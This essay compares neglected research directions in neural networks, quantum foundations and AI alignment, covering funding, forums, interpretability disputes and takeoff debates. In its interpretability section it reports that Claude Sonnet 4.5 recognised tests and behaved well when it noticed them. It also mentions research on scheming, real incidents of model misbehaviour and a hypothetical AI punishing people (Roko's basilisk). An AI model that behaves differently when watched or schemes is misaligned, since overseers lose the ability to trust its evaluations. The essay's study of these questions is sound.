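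Papert admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to keep money and effort out of misleading applications. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered political hostility from both Papert and Minsky. Grossberg had reasons to be bitter, but his account and Papert's admission together are fair evidence that the two men discouraged neural network research.

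Olazaran's explanation needs some caution. He starts from a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute, so he was likely to conclude that social factors ended this one. His own interviews also support a more ordinary, technical explanation. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, said a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

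### The revivals of 1986 and 2012

A few people kept working on neural networks, including Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1974 Paul Werbos described a suitable training method in a Harvard thesis that got little attention. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made essentially the same method famous under the name backpropagation.

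Training examples give the correct final output but not the correct value for each middle unit, which had made networks with middle units hard to train. Backpropagation uses the final error to calculate how each middle unit should have responded. If the output was too low and a middle unit pushes the output up, that unit should have been more active, so the method strengthens the connections that activate it. The calculation requires units that respond smoothly. Rosenblatt's units jumped between 0 and 1, so a tiny change to a weight usually had no effect and didn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

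One of the 1986 demonstrations was a network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 rounds of training. Papert wrote that the new demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and concluded that cultural fashion had brought neural networks back. This argument was awkward for him, because if he was right, the field had lost sixteen years. He and Minsky also warned, reasonably for 1988, that networks that worked on toy problems might fail on large ones.

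In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and entered it in a contest to name the main object in a picture. Given five guesses per picture, the network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years, most researchers in image recognition had switched to neural networks.

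### Was it the book or the computers?

The main rival explanation is that neural networks needed data and computing power that didn't exist yet. One commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay shared on LessWrong, argues that special hardware for neural networks was possible decades ago but would have used an unaffordable amount of silicon.

The 2012 result clearly depended on computing power and data that were not available in 1970. Training that network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Control Data 6600, the fastest computer for most of the late 1960s, could do about 3 million a second, so it would have needed about 5,000 years. No one in 1970 could have collected a million labelled digital photographs either.

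The CDC 6600 could probably have trained a smaller network. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits from American envelopes, using 7,291 examples. It misread about 5% of new digits, and banks later used networks developed from it to read cheques. Training took roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, which the 6600 could have done in about six hours at full speed and perhaps a few days in practice. But LeCun's group knew what to try, while somebody in 1970 would have needed many failed runs on a machine that cost millions of dollars.

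So earlier attention could plausibly have brought backpropagation and a useful digit reader forward by ten or fifteen years, but it would have sped up later advances much less. Researchers were free to work on neural networks after 1986, and many did, but they still took 26 years to reach the photograph contest.

Better evidence could help show whether Minsky and Papert's book or a shortage of computing power and data did more to hold neural networks back. If funding agencies' files contain proposals from the early 1970s for training networks with several layers, the reviewers' reasons would show whether they were citing the book or the price of computers. Researchers could also test what they can build within a 1970 computing budget, counting failed runs. Historians could look more closely at countries where MIT had less influence. If the book was the main obstacle, researchers in Japan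 should have pulled far ahead. Amari did publish a way of training a middle layer in 1967, and Fukushima's layered network of 1980 resembles later image recognisers, but neither led to a widely used product at the time. This suggests that the shortage of computing power and data was a large part of the problem.

### What Bell made testable

The quantum case concerns photons, the particles of light. Light vibrates in a particular direction, and a filter called a polariser either passes or stops each photon. Some atoms emit photons in pairs. Quantum theory predicts that if both photons in a pair meet polarisers set at the same angle, either both pass or neither does, even when they are far apart.

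The obvious explanation is that the photons leave the atom with matching instructions, which physicists call hidden variables. These are local if the setting of one polariser has no effect on what happens at the other. By the 1950s most physicists thought that no experiment could settle whether hidden variables existed, and that the question was therefore a matter of taste. In a paper dated 1964, John Bell, a physicist from Belfast who worked at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, showed that an experiment could test for local hidden variables.

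A simplified version of his argument uses three angles: 0°, 60° and 120°. Instructions must say "pass" or "stop" for each angle. There are three angles and only two possible answers, so at least two of the answers must match. If *P*(*a*, *b*) is the chance that the two photons do the same thing when one meets a polariser at angle *a* and the other at angle *b*, then

$$P(0°,60°)+P(60°,120°)+P(0°,120°)\ge 1.$$

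In quantum theory, each of these chances is cos² 60°, or a quarter, so they add up to only three quarters. Local instructions and quantum theory therefore can't both be right.

Hardly anyone noticed Bell's paper at first. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) counts only three papers that cited it before Clauser took it up in print in 1969. One was by Bell himself, and the other two missed its point. Stigma doesn't fully explain this neglect, since even David Bohm and Louis de Broglie, the leading supporters of hidden variables, were slow to see what Bell had done. Physics Today's review of the historian David Kaiser's book *How the Hippies Saved Physics* also rejects the idea that Bell's work remained obscure the whole time until 1975.

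Clauser came across Bell's paper by chance in a library while he was a graduate student at Columbia, according to Live Science. With Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, he adapted its argument to real equipment, which misses most photons, by adding some assumptions about the detectors. In 1972 Clauser and Stuart Freedman, working at Berkeley, published the first experimental result. Under local hidden-variable theories, a certain combination of their counts could not exceed 0.25. Quantum theory predicted 0.301, and they measured 0.300 ± 0.008.

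At Harvard, Holt and Francis Pipkin got a result that contradicted quantum theory. They trusted the theory more than their own experiment and never published the result. Clauser repeated their experiment, hoping to overthrow quantum theory, but his results again agreed with the theory.

### What did it cost to ask?

Clauser recalled thirty years later that his former adviser had written letters warning employers not to hire him for such "junk science" experiments. There is also evidence of doubts about his work from the time. In August 1972, Shimony wrote to Clauser that the head of a physics department had asked a colleague whether Clauser's work was real physics. None of the departments Clauser applied to gave him a job.

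Others had similar trouble. When Edward Fry of Texas A&M asked the National Science Foundation to fund a test, the reviewers, as he remembered it, broadly advised the agency not to waste money on fruitless pursuits. He got money elsewhere by presenting the test as one of many uses for a new technique. According to *The Quantum Dissidents*, a Physics Today review of Freire's later book, Klaus Tausk's adviser refused to attend his thesis defence after Tausk criticised the accepted view of measurement, and the examiners nearly failed him. When Alain Aspect brought Bell a plan for a better experiment, Bell first asked whether Aspect had a permanent position.

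The stigma varied. Physics jobs were scarce in the early 1970s, so Clauser might have struggled to find one anyway. Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, got him the resources for his experiment. Holt met a lack of interest at Harvard but little prejudice. When the author David Wick asked several of the experimenters whether the work had harmed their standing, funding or job prospects, each said no. Freire disagrees, mainly because of what happened to Clauser.

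Discussion of quantum foundations survived partly because physicists had meetings and a newsletter where they could pursue it. A 1970 summer school in Varenna, Italy, drew 84 people, and many of those working on Bell's theorem first met there. From 1973 to 1984 a Swiss philosophical association published *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed newsletter, without the usual refereeing so that people could argue quickly and try out speculative ideas. About 60 authors wrote for it. In 1976 Bell helped organise a meeting in Sicily, where Clauser and Fry presented new results. Clauser described the meeting as the moment when the "quantum subculture" came into the open.

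Aspect's experiments of 1981 and 1982 made the subject respectable. In one, the measurement settings changed while the photons were in flight, so neither side could easily have adjusted to the other. Bell died in 1990, and in 2022 Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments*, they had pursued the prizewinning work despite discouragement and indifference.

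### Which delay was the field's fault?

| | Neural networks | Quantum foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Available at the time? | Layered networks yes, but no well-known way to train them | Yes, from 1964 |
| Discouraged by influential people? | Yes, though much of the work had already stopped | Yes, though not everywhere |
| Supported later? | Yes | Yes, but quantum theory passed the tests |
| Could earlier work have succeeded? | On small tasks | Yes, by about 1967 |

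Physicists have less excuse for the delay. In 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley measured pairs of photons with an apparatus much like the one Clauser later used. They hadn't heard of Bell's paper, and they set their polarisers only at 0° and 90° to each other, where local hidden variables and quantum theory agree. With other angles and better polarisers, they could have obtained Clauser and Freedman's result five years earlier.

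The longer delay may have come before Bell's theorem. Bell had doubts about quantum theory as a student, but Scientific American's *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, an excerpt from Kaiser's book, describes how he kept them to himself to protect his career. In 1953 he offered to give a talk in Birmingham on either the foundations of quantum theory or particle accelerators. His supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, chose accelerators, perhaps only because he wanted to hear about them, and Bell set the foundations aside for ten years.

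Shimony had put the odds at a million to one that quantum theory would pass Clauser's test, and it did. The physicists who had told Clauser to expect this were right about the result but wrong to think that a predictable result would be useless. The experiments ruled out a class of explanations that had seemed like common sense, and entanglement, the effect they confirmed, became central to research on quantum computing and cryptography. By contrast, Minsky and Papert's prediction about layered networks was wrong, but they were right to call the problem worth investigating.

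## Who steers the agenda in AI alignment, and how?

AI alignment was once a neglected topic itself. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the online publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, also spoke to Transformer and compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field responded by setting up its own funding, training and places to publish. The physicists who kept quantum foundations alive with a mimeographed newsletter had done something similar on a much smaller scale.

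The article argues that this community now has the faults of a closed circle. That criticism extends to Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, a foundation at the centre of the circle.

### The main people and institutions

The oldest institution in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's essays, or a very long Harry Potter story he wrote, helped persuade them to join the field. MIRI became known for agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal reasoning agent is. Yudkowsky also started the forum LessWrong, which has a more selective offshoot called the Alignment Forum.

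Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment. It assumes that people will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own safety teams, which can study models that outsiders can't. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

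Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this community produces and spreads ideas. In a summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they contend that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, and they examine four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities could reinforce one another without anyone arguing against other topics. A student might get career advice that recommends AI safety, read a forecast that makes the work seem urgent, learn from papers what the work looks like, and then enter a competition that rewards more of it.

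The field is small, though its size depends on who is included. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. They found 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these, 1,233 wrote only about safety, 1,003 only about ethics and 2,328 about both. These figures omit people who publish only on forums, but they suggest that regular safety researchers number in the low thousands. Presumably fewer work on the risks of much more advanced AI.

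### Grants and training

Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. US government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field depend on private donors, many of them with ties to effective altruism. Applicants who guess what a donor wants may drop their other ideas before writing a proposal, and those ideas never appear in a list of rejected proposals. Having several donors helps less if they take advice from the same people, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

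Coefficient has gone further than most gatekeepers in explaining its views. In 2019 it started a team to examine the beliefs behind its spending, including the hypothesis that advanced AI would arrive soon and be dangerous. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team wanted a thoughtful person who didn't trust the staff to be able to follow their reasoning and say where it went wrong. The team published long reports on when AI might match human abilities, how quickly it might then improve and whether it might seize power. Outsiders can respond to these reports, but the foundation still decides whether a response is good enough to change its funding.

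Donors also pay for the programmes that train newcomers. The best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with established mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants for each place, proposing a topic that no mentor works on is risky. In Akerlof and Michaillat's earlier model of academic hiring, an approach could prevail merely because its advisers trained more students. A programme that lasts months can have this effect much sooner than a doctorate.

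### Forums and votes

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and votes from members with a good record count for more. Suppose a newcomer's vote counts for 1 and an established member's strongest vote counts for 8. Four established members can then cancel out the approval of 32 newcomers. The system protects the forum from crowds who know little about the subject, but also gives the field's existing tastes a good deal of weight.

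The Alignment Forum is stricter. New members must first gain "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that having a job in alignment isn't enough.

Forum rules would matter less if everyone also published elsewhere. In 2023 Krueger wrote about why safety researchers outside universities say they avoid the usual machine-learning conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write conference papers, and others said they were too busy. The most revealing answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People in that position will seldom have their work judged by someone with different training.

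Researchers in the field have at least noticed that they defer to one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers what mistakes their community had made, and told them to give their own views as far as possible rather than defer to others.

### What companies let their researchers publish

A company's publication rules can affect a project before it starts. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The former employee said this influenced which projects people were willing to take on, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not release. Another former OpenAI researcher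 said that papers on the benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than papers on its downsides.

This resembles the self-censorship that Kempner and colleagues described. But two former employees of one company are thin evidence about the whole industry, and the rules have changed. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought that would be harder now. Transformer dates the stricter rules at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, when the companies began to turn their research into products.

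### Friends, and what they are good for

The same people have worked in several parts of the field. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired former Coefficient staff. By late 2025 Christiano headed safety at a US government centre for AI standards, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Carlsmith led Coefficient's team on AI beliefs before he moved to Anthropic. He showed his post about the move to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

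Many of these people also share offices, houses and friends in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. They are an informal elite of the kind Freeman described. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith.

A close-knit community has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired a small team, said that choosing someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also a weak alternative, because overworked reviewers increasingly delegate reviews to ChatGPT.

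The strongest argument for the closed circle is that there would probably have been very little alignment research if researchers had needed the approval of computer science departments in 2005. They needed support from elsewhere, much as Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck needed Ehrenfest's. But physicists could take their ideas to Leiden as well as Copenhagen, while someone discouraged by the alignment community's leaders in 2015 had few other places to take an idea about advanced AI.

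A small research community can also be too uncritical of its own ideas. In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, a group of researchers examined studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of these studies, and that those authors belonged to a community that already expected very powerful AI soon. The group compared the work to research on ape language fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. The group still took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments.

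### Which harms count as safety?

The name of a field can also steer its agenda. The simplest definition of AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, show that many people in the field accept this definition when asked but don't apply it. They often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal and concentrate on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

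Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. In their network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Only 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 90.7%. So the link between the fields depends on a few people and would weaken if they left.

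The divide is probably less sharp than these numbers suggest. Half of the authors with two or more papers counted as mixed, although a single keyword from the other side was enough for that. Scientists in any field also write mostly with people who study the same thing. Two groups can work apart because they use different methods or disagree about what is urgent, without anyone steering people away.

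Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, come closer to showing discouragement. They surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as experiments on how people respond to a chatbot. Researchers who studied AI's social side rated such methods about 0.74 points more useful than methods without human subjects. Among technical researchers the gap was 0.32 points smaller, and they also collaborated less across disciplines.

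Some of the interviews describe gatekeeping plainly. One student's mentors opposed work with human subjects. Another student had failed to interest an adviser in social questions and planned to slip them into a doctorate while "on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies without being told to, because she expected colleagues to think she was doing "woman" research.

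These cases may not be typical, because people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human studies than most. Of those surveyed, 71% worked in universities, so the results are weak evidence about the nonprofits and companies. Survey respondents rated how much each obstacle affected them on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and harm to their careers only 0.93. Most of them seem to avoid human studies because the work is slow and expensive.

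### How did mechanistic interpretability become so popular?

The clearest dispute over who steers alignment research is about mechanistic interpretability, a topic that many people took up. It tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings, a little like working out what a program does from its machine code. The podcaster Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Its best-known pioneer, Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic. In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of this work and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

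A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, that mechanistic interpretability was likely to fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He and Hiscott wrote that the attention a topic gets should depend on its track record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

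Most of the article is about the track record. One early technique highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random numbers, so the technique can't have revealed much about what the network had learned. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different set of texts it responded to another kind. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of a large model that handled one task, and found that its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

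The article also argues more generally that a short summary of a leading model will probably leave out the rare cases, where a system is most likely to do something dangerous. The numbers that define such a model take up terabytes, and people want an explanation about a paragraph long.

The newest of the methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised was the sparse autoencoder. While a model works, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list *x* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

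$$x\approx\hat x=f_1d_1+f_2d_2+\dots+f_md_m.$$

Each *dᵢ* is a pattern, ideally one that stands for a single idea, and *fᵢ* is how strongly it is present. Nearly all the *fᵢ* should be zero. A simple version learns the patterns by making

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,(f_1+f_2+\dots+f_m)$$

as small as possible. The first part is the error in the rebuilt list, the second is a penalty for using many patterns, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

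Researchers could keep improving this score without finding out whether the patterns were useful, and DeepMind's team says this happened to it. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 and announced a much broader change that December. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team spent much of 2024 on the method and made "significant tactical errors". They had expected a detector built from these patterns to cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. They now choose practical tasks that show whether a method helps, and say that a nearly complete explanation of a model still seems far out of reach.

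Some interpretability work did prove useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week as DeepMind's announcement, Neel Nanda named this result as an influence on the team's new thinking. But the result offers little support for the original programme, because the method adjusts a pattern spread across many neurons without explaining how the model works step by step. This approach is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

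### Did leaders and funders cause the boom?

The charge against Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers is plausible, but Hendrycks and Hiscott offer no grant figures or testimony to support it. Hendrycks isn't a neutral judge, since he works on a rival approach that the article recommends. The article itself contains another explanation, that mathematically minded people like the idea of a complete, orderly account of a machine. Students could also do the work on small models without a company's computers.

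Amodei gave reasons for the research that don't depend on anyone's standing. For example, the law sometimes requires that a decision be explainable, and scientists would like to know what patterns AI has found in DNA and proteins. The company he runs has also invested heavily in the subject, so his enthusiasm is partly promotional.

There is some evidence that incentives drew people into mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics who had long studied language models were adopting the label, and explained, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Other academics complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they didn't read the older literature. A commenter on DeepMind's post, who cites Hendrycks's articles as their own work, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah and called the disappointing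 outcome entirely foreseeable.

But nobody silenced the critics. The same commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety. An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, appeared on the field's own forum, where anyone could read it. If influential people made the topic seem more important than it was, they did so by praising and funding it.

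The harm came mostly from accepting a topic that didn't merit the attention, and small tests can greatly reduce that harm. Suppose five people spend six months, or two and a half person-years, finding out whether a popular method beats a simple alternative. If a bad result leads only 10 of 200 researchers to change direction a year sooner, the test saves ten person-years, four times what it took to run. DeepMind's team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had run such tests from the start.

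Anthropic's interpretability team changed course a year after DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, and now prefers research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain real incidents in which its models misbehaved.

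Hendrycks and Hiscott have therefore been largely right about the original goal so far, but their claim that returns were "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious version could succeed with more time.

The change of course also steers the field. Nanda and colleagues call on other researchers to join them, and people who took up sparse autoencoders because DeepMind and Anthropic did may now drop them for the same reason. One reader of the post objected that constantly asking how research will be useful discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many great discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small practical steps. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, took up a similar complaint in a 2026 retrospective on the field. Practical tests do give the new approach a safeguard that the old one lacked, since they can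 show that a leader's favourite method has failed.

### Topics that leaders ruled out openly

In a few cases, leaders have discouraged a topic because they thought discussing it would do harm. The most famous case began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it, to give them a reason to help now. The threat could work only on people who had thought about it, so reading the argument would supposedly put the reader in danger.

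Yudkowsky rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. He later explained that he hadn't believed the argument as Roko stated it. He was shocked that someone who thought they had found a dangerous idea would publish it, and he worried that a better version might exist.

The ban backfired by drawing attention to the idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. People who had never heard of LessWrong learned that its founder had banned the topic. Members who considered the argument silly couldn't say so on the site, so outsiders saw the alarm but not the rebuttals. Some early members think almost nobody would remember the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone. Others still defend the deletion, arguing that Roko was reckless to publish the argument if he believed it, or unkind if he didn't.

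The ban was at least a visible form of gatekeeping. Everyone knew who had imposed it and what it covered, and people argued about it for years.

A quieter case in 2019 concerned s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Some of the people who worry most about them also hold pessimistic views, such as that future happiness may not make up for future suffering. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked on s-risks, and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy developed two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future. In one, they encouraged the wider community to mention the concerns of people who focus on suffering. In the other, they asked writers with pessimistic views to present them carefully, for instance by stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, and to consider how readers might misunderstand them. This worry was reasonable, since a reader who decides that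 the world would be better off empty could conceivably act on that belief.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who had worked on these questions, published a long criticism that year. He objected that the guidelines had circulated privately and that people with influence over funding were affecting how others wrote about an open question in ethics.

The guidelines were much milder than the basilisk ban, since they didn't forbid any view and each side made concessions to the other. But they were harder to correct in one respect, because a reader of a cautious paper couldn't tell whether the author had doubts about pessimism or was following advice the reader had never seen. Few organisations paid for research on s-risks, so authors had good reason to follow the advice even if nobody would have punished them for ignoring it.

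## Which dismissed directions in alignment were later borne out?

Most of the directions that leading alignment researchers have discouraged are too recent to judge, but four dismissed directions have a longer record. One is the expectation that AI would advance gradually, and the research strategy Paul Christiano based on it. The others are slowing AI down, agent foundations, and some alignment concepts that machine-learning researchers outside the field dismissed.

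Much of the evidence comes from Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and in 2026 began publishing a long, critical history of the field. Ngo gives names and admits his own mistakes. But he now works on agent foundations, and he didn't show the account to most of the people in it before publishing it.

### Sudden or gradual progress

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog how fast AI would progress. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could become far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought useful improvements are mostly small, come from many places and spread among competitors, so no single project would leave everyone else behind.

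How quickly AI would improve affected what was worth studying. If AI went from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, researchers would get no useful practice on weaker systems and would have to work out the theory beforehand. If it improved over years, they could learn from each generation of systems. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, chose to work on theory.

In 2016, Christiano argued that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He suggested that researchers should therefore learn to align the kind of system they already had. He reported that some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that "aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible".

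In 2018 Christiano proposed a testable definition of gradual progress, or "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double.

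Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. The standard objection is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours and no technology, so a small difference in design can produce an enormous difference in ability. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. AI developers are trying to make every version useful, so they should find most of the intermediate steps.

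In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) judges that Christiano "has been vindicated" in expecting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky first predicted. That is right for progress so far, since AI systems have improved over years, in public, at several competing companies. But Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Neither has happened, so nobody can yet say whether he was right by that definition.

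Ngo also thinks events have vindicated the idea that AGI wouldn't need a new theory of intelligence. Few people believed this, even at DeepMind. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher there, argued in a talk that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo remembers Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, as almost the only other person there who was sympathetic. As Leike predicted, progress was faster than his colleagues expected, though his date was too early.

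Hardly anybody suppressed these ideas. Hanson made his case on the same blog as Yudkowsky, and MIRI gave a reason for doubting Christiano's approach. Christiano went on to work at OpenAI and had more influence on alignment research than almost anyone. Earlier attention to these ideas wouldn't have helped much. In 2008 there were no capable neural networks to experiment on, and Christiano wrote about prosaic alignment only four years after the 2012 ImageNet contest made such networks popular.

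### Did the research strategy work?

Ngo accepts Christiano's prediction about how people would build AI but thinks Christiano's research strategy for making it safe mostly failed.

The strategy's central problem was how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a model that imitates a person. Many copies of the model work together on a question too hard for one of them, a new model learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats. If each step preserves the original person's good intentions, the final system should be capable and safe. Yudkowsky objected that the proposal hides the difficulty in the interactions between the copies, and Ngo broadly agrees.

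In practice, Christiano and his colleagues spent much of their time on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers the second predicts they will prefer. The method was supposed to be a step towards ways of supervising much more capable systems. According to Ngo, those were never really developed, and companies increasingly had AI systems check other AI systems instead.

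Training with human feedback made language models much more useful. OpenAI found that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times as large trained only on sample answers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, points out that the smaller model had trained on the preferences of the people who then judged it, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Ngo concludes that alignment research helped make ChatGPT possible, and so drew billions of dollars into the race to build AGI. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good sample conversations.

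That criticism of the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the strategy worked. The best-known product of prosaic alignment made AI more obedient and more popular, but it is much less clear that this brought researchers closer to controlling a system more capable than they are. One reader of Ngo's history replied that safety research had become surprisingly good and that events had strongly vindicated Christiano's outlook. When asked what seemed promising, the reader listed work such as mathematical theories of how networks learn and what an agent is. Ngo pointed out that nobody had promoted that work as prosaic alignment.

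### How fast will AI progress from here?

AI progress could be gradual at first and still speed up suddenly later. Several researchers, including Christiano, take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", though Ngo doesn't expect one. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the supply of hardware is fixed. Let *K* be the total research done so far, and let the quality of the software be proportional to *K* to the power *r*. Since better software does research faster, *K* grows at the rate

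$$\frac{dK}{dt}=c\,K^{r},$$

where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of *K* then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows. If *r* is 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take about 3.4 years in the model. In reality, something would stop this, but perhaps not before the software had become vastly better.

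The disagreement is about whether *r* is above or below 1, and whether a shortage of hardware for experiments would slow research no matter how good the software became. If *r* turns out to be well above 1, Christiano will have been right about the first decade or so, and Yudkowsky may still be right about what follows.

### A topic people avoided

People in the alignment field had worried about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade before the public heard much about them. One obvious response was to try to build it more slowly, but Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the people around her had "historically dismissed and ignored" this idea. She described a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, although people did discuss milder versions under other names. Their usual first answer, she wrote, was "of course not",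 and then they stopped thinking about it.

Grace collected the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI down. They argued that if careful people slowed down, reckless ones would win the race, and that the whole world would have to agree, which seemed hopeless. They also said that campaigning against AI companies would betray friends who worked there and might otherwise listen to warnings about safety. Grace suspected some less respectable motives too, such as technology lovers' dislike of sounding like Luddites and some people's hope that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives.

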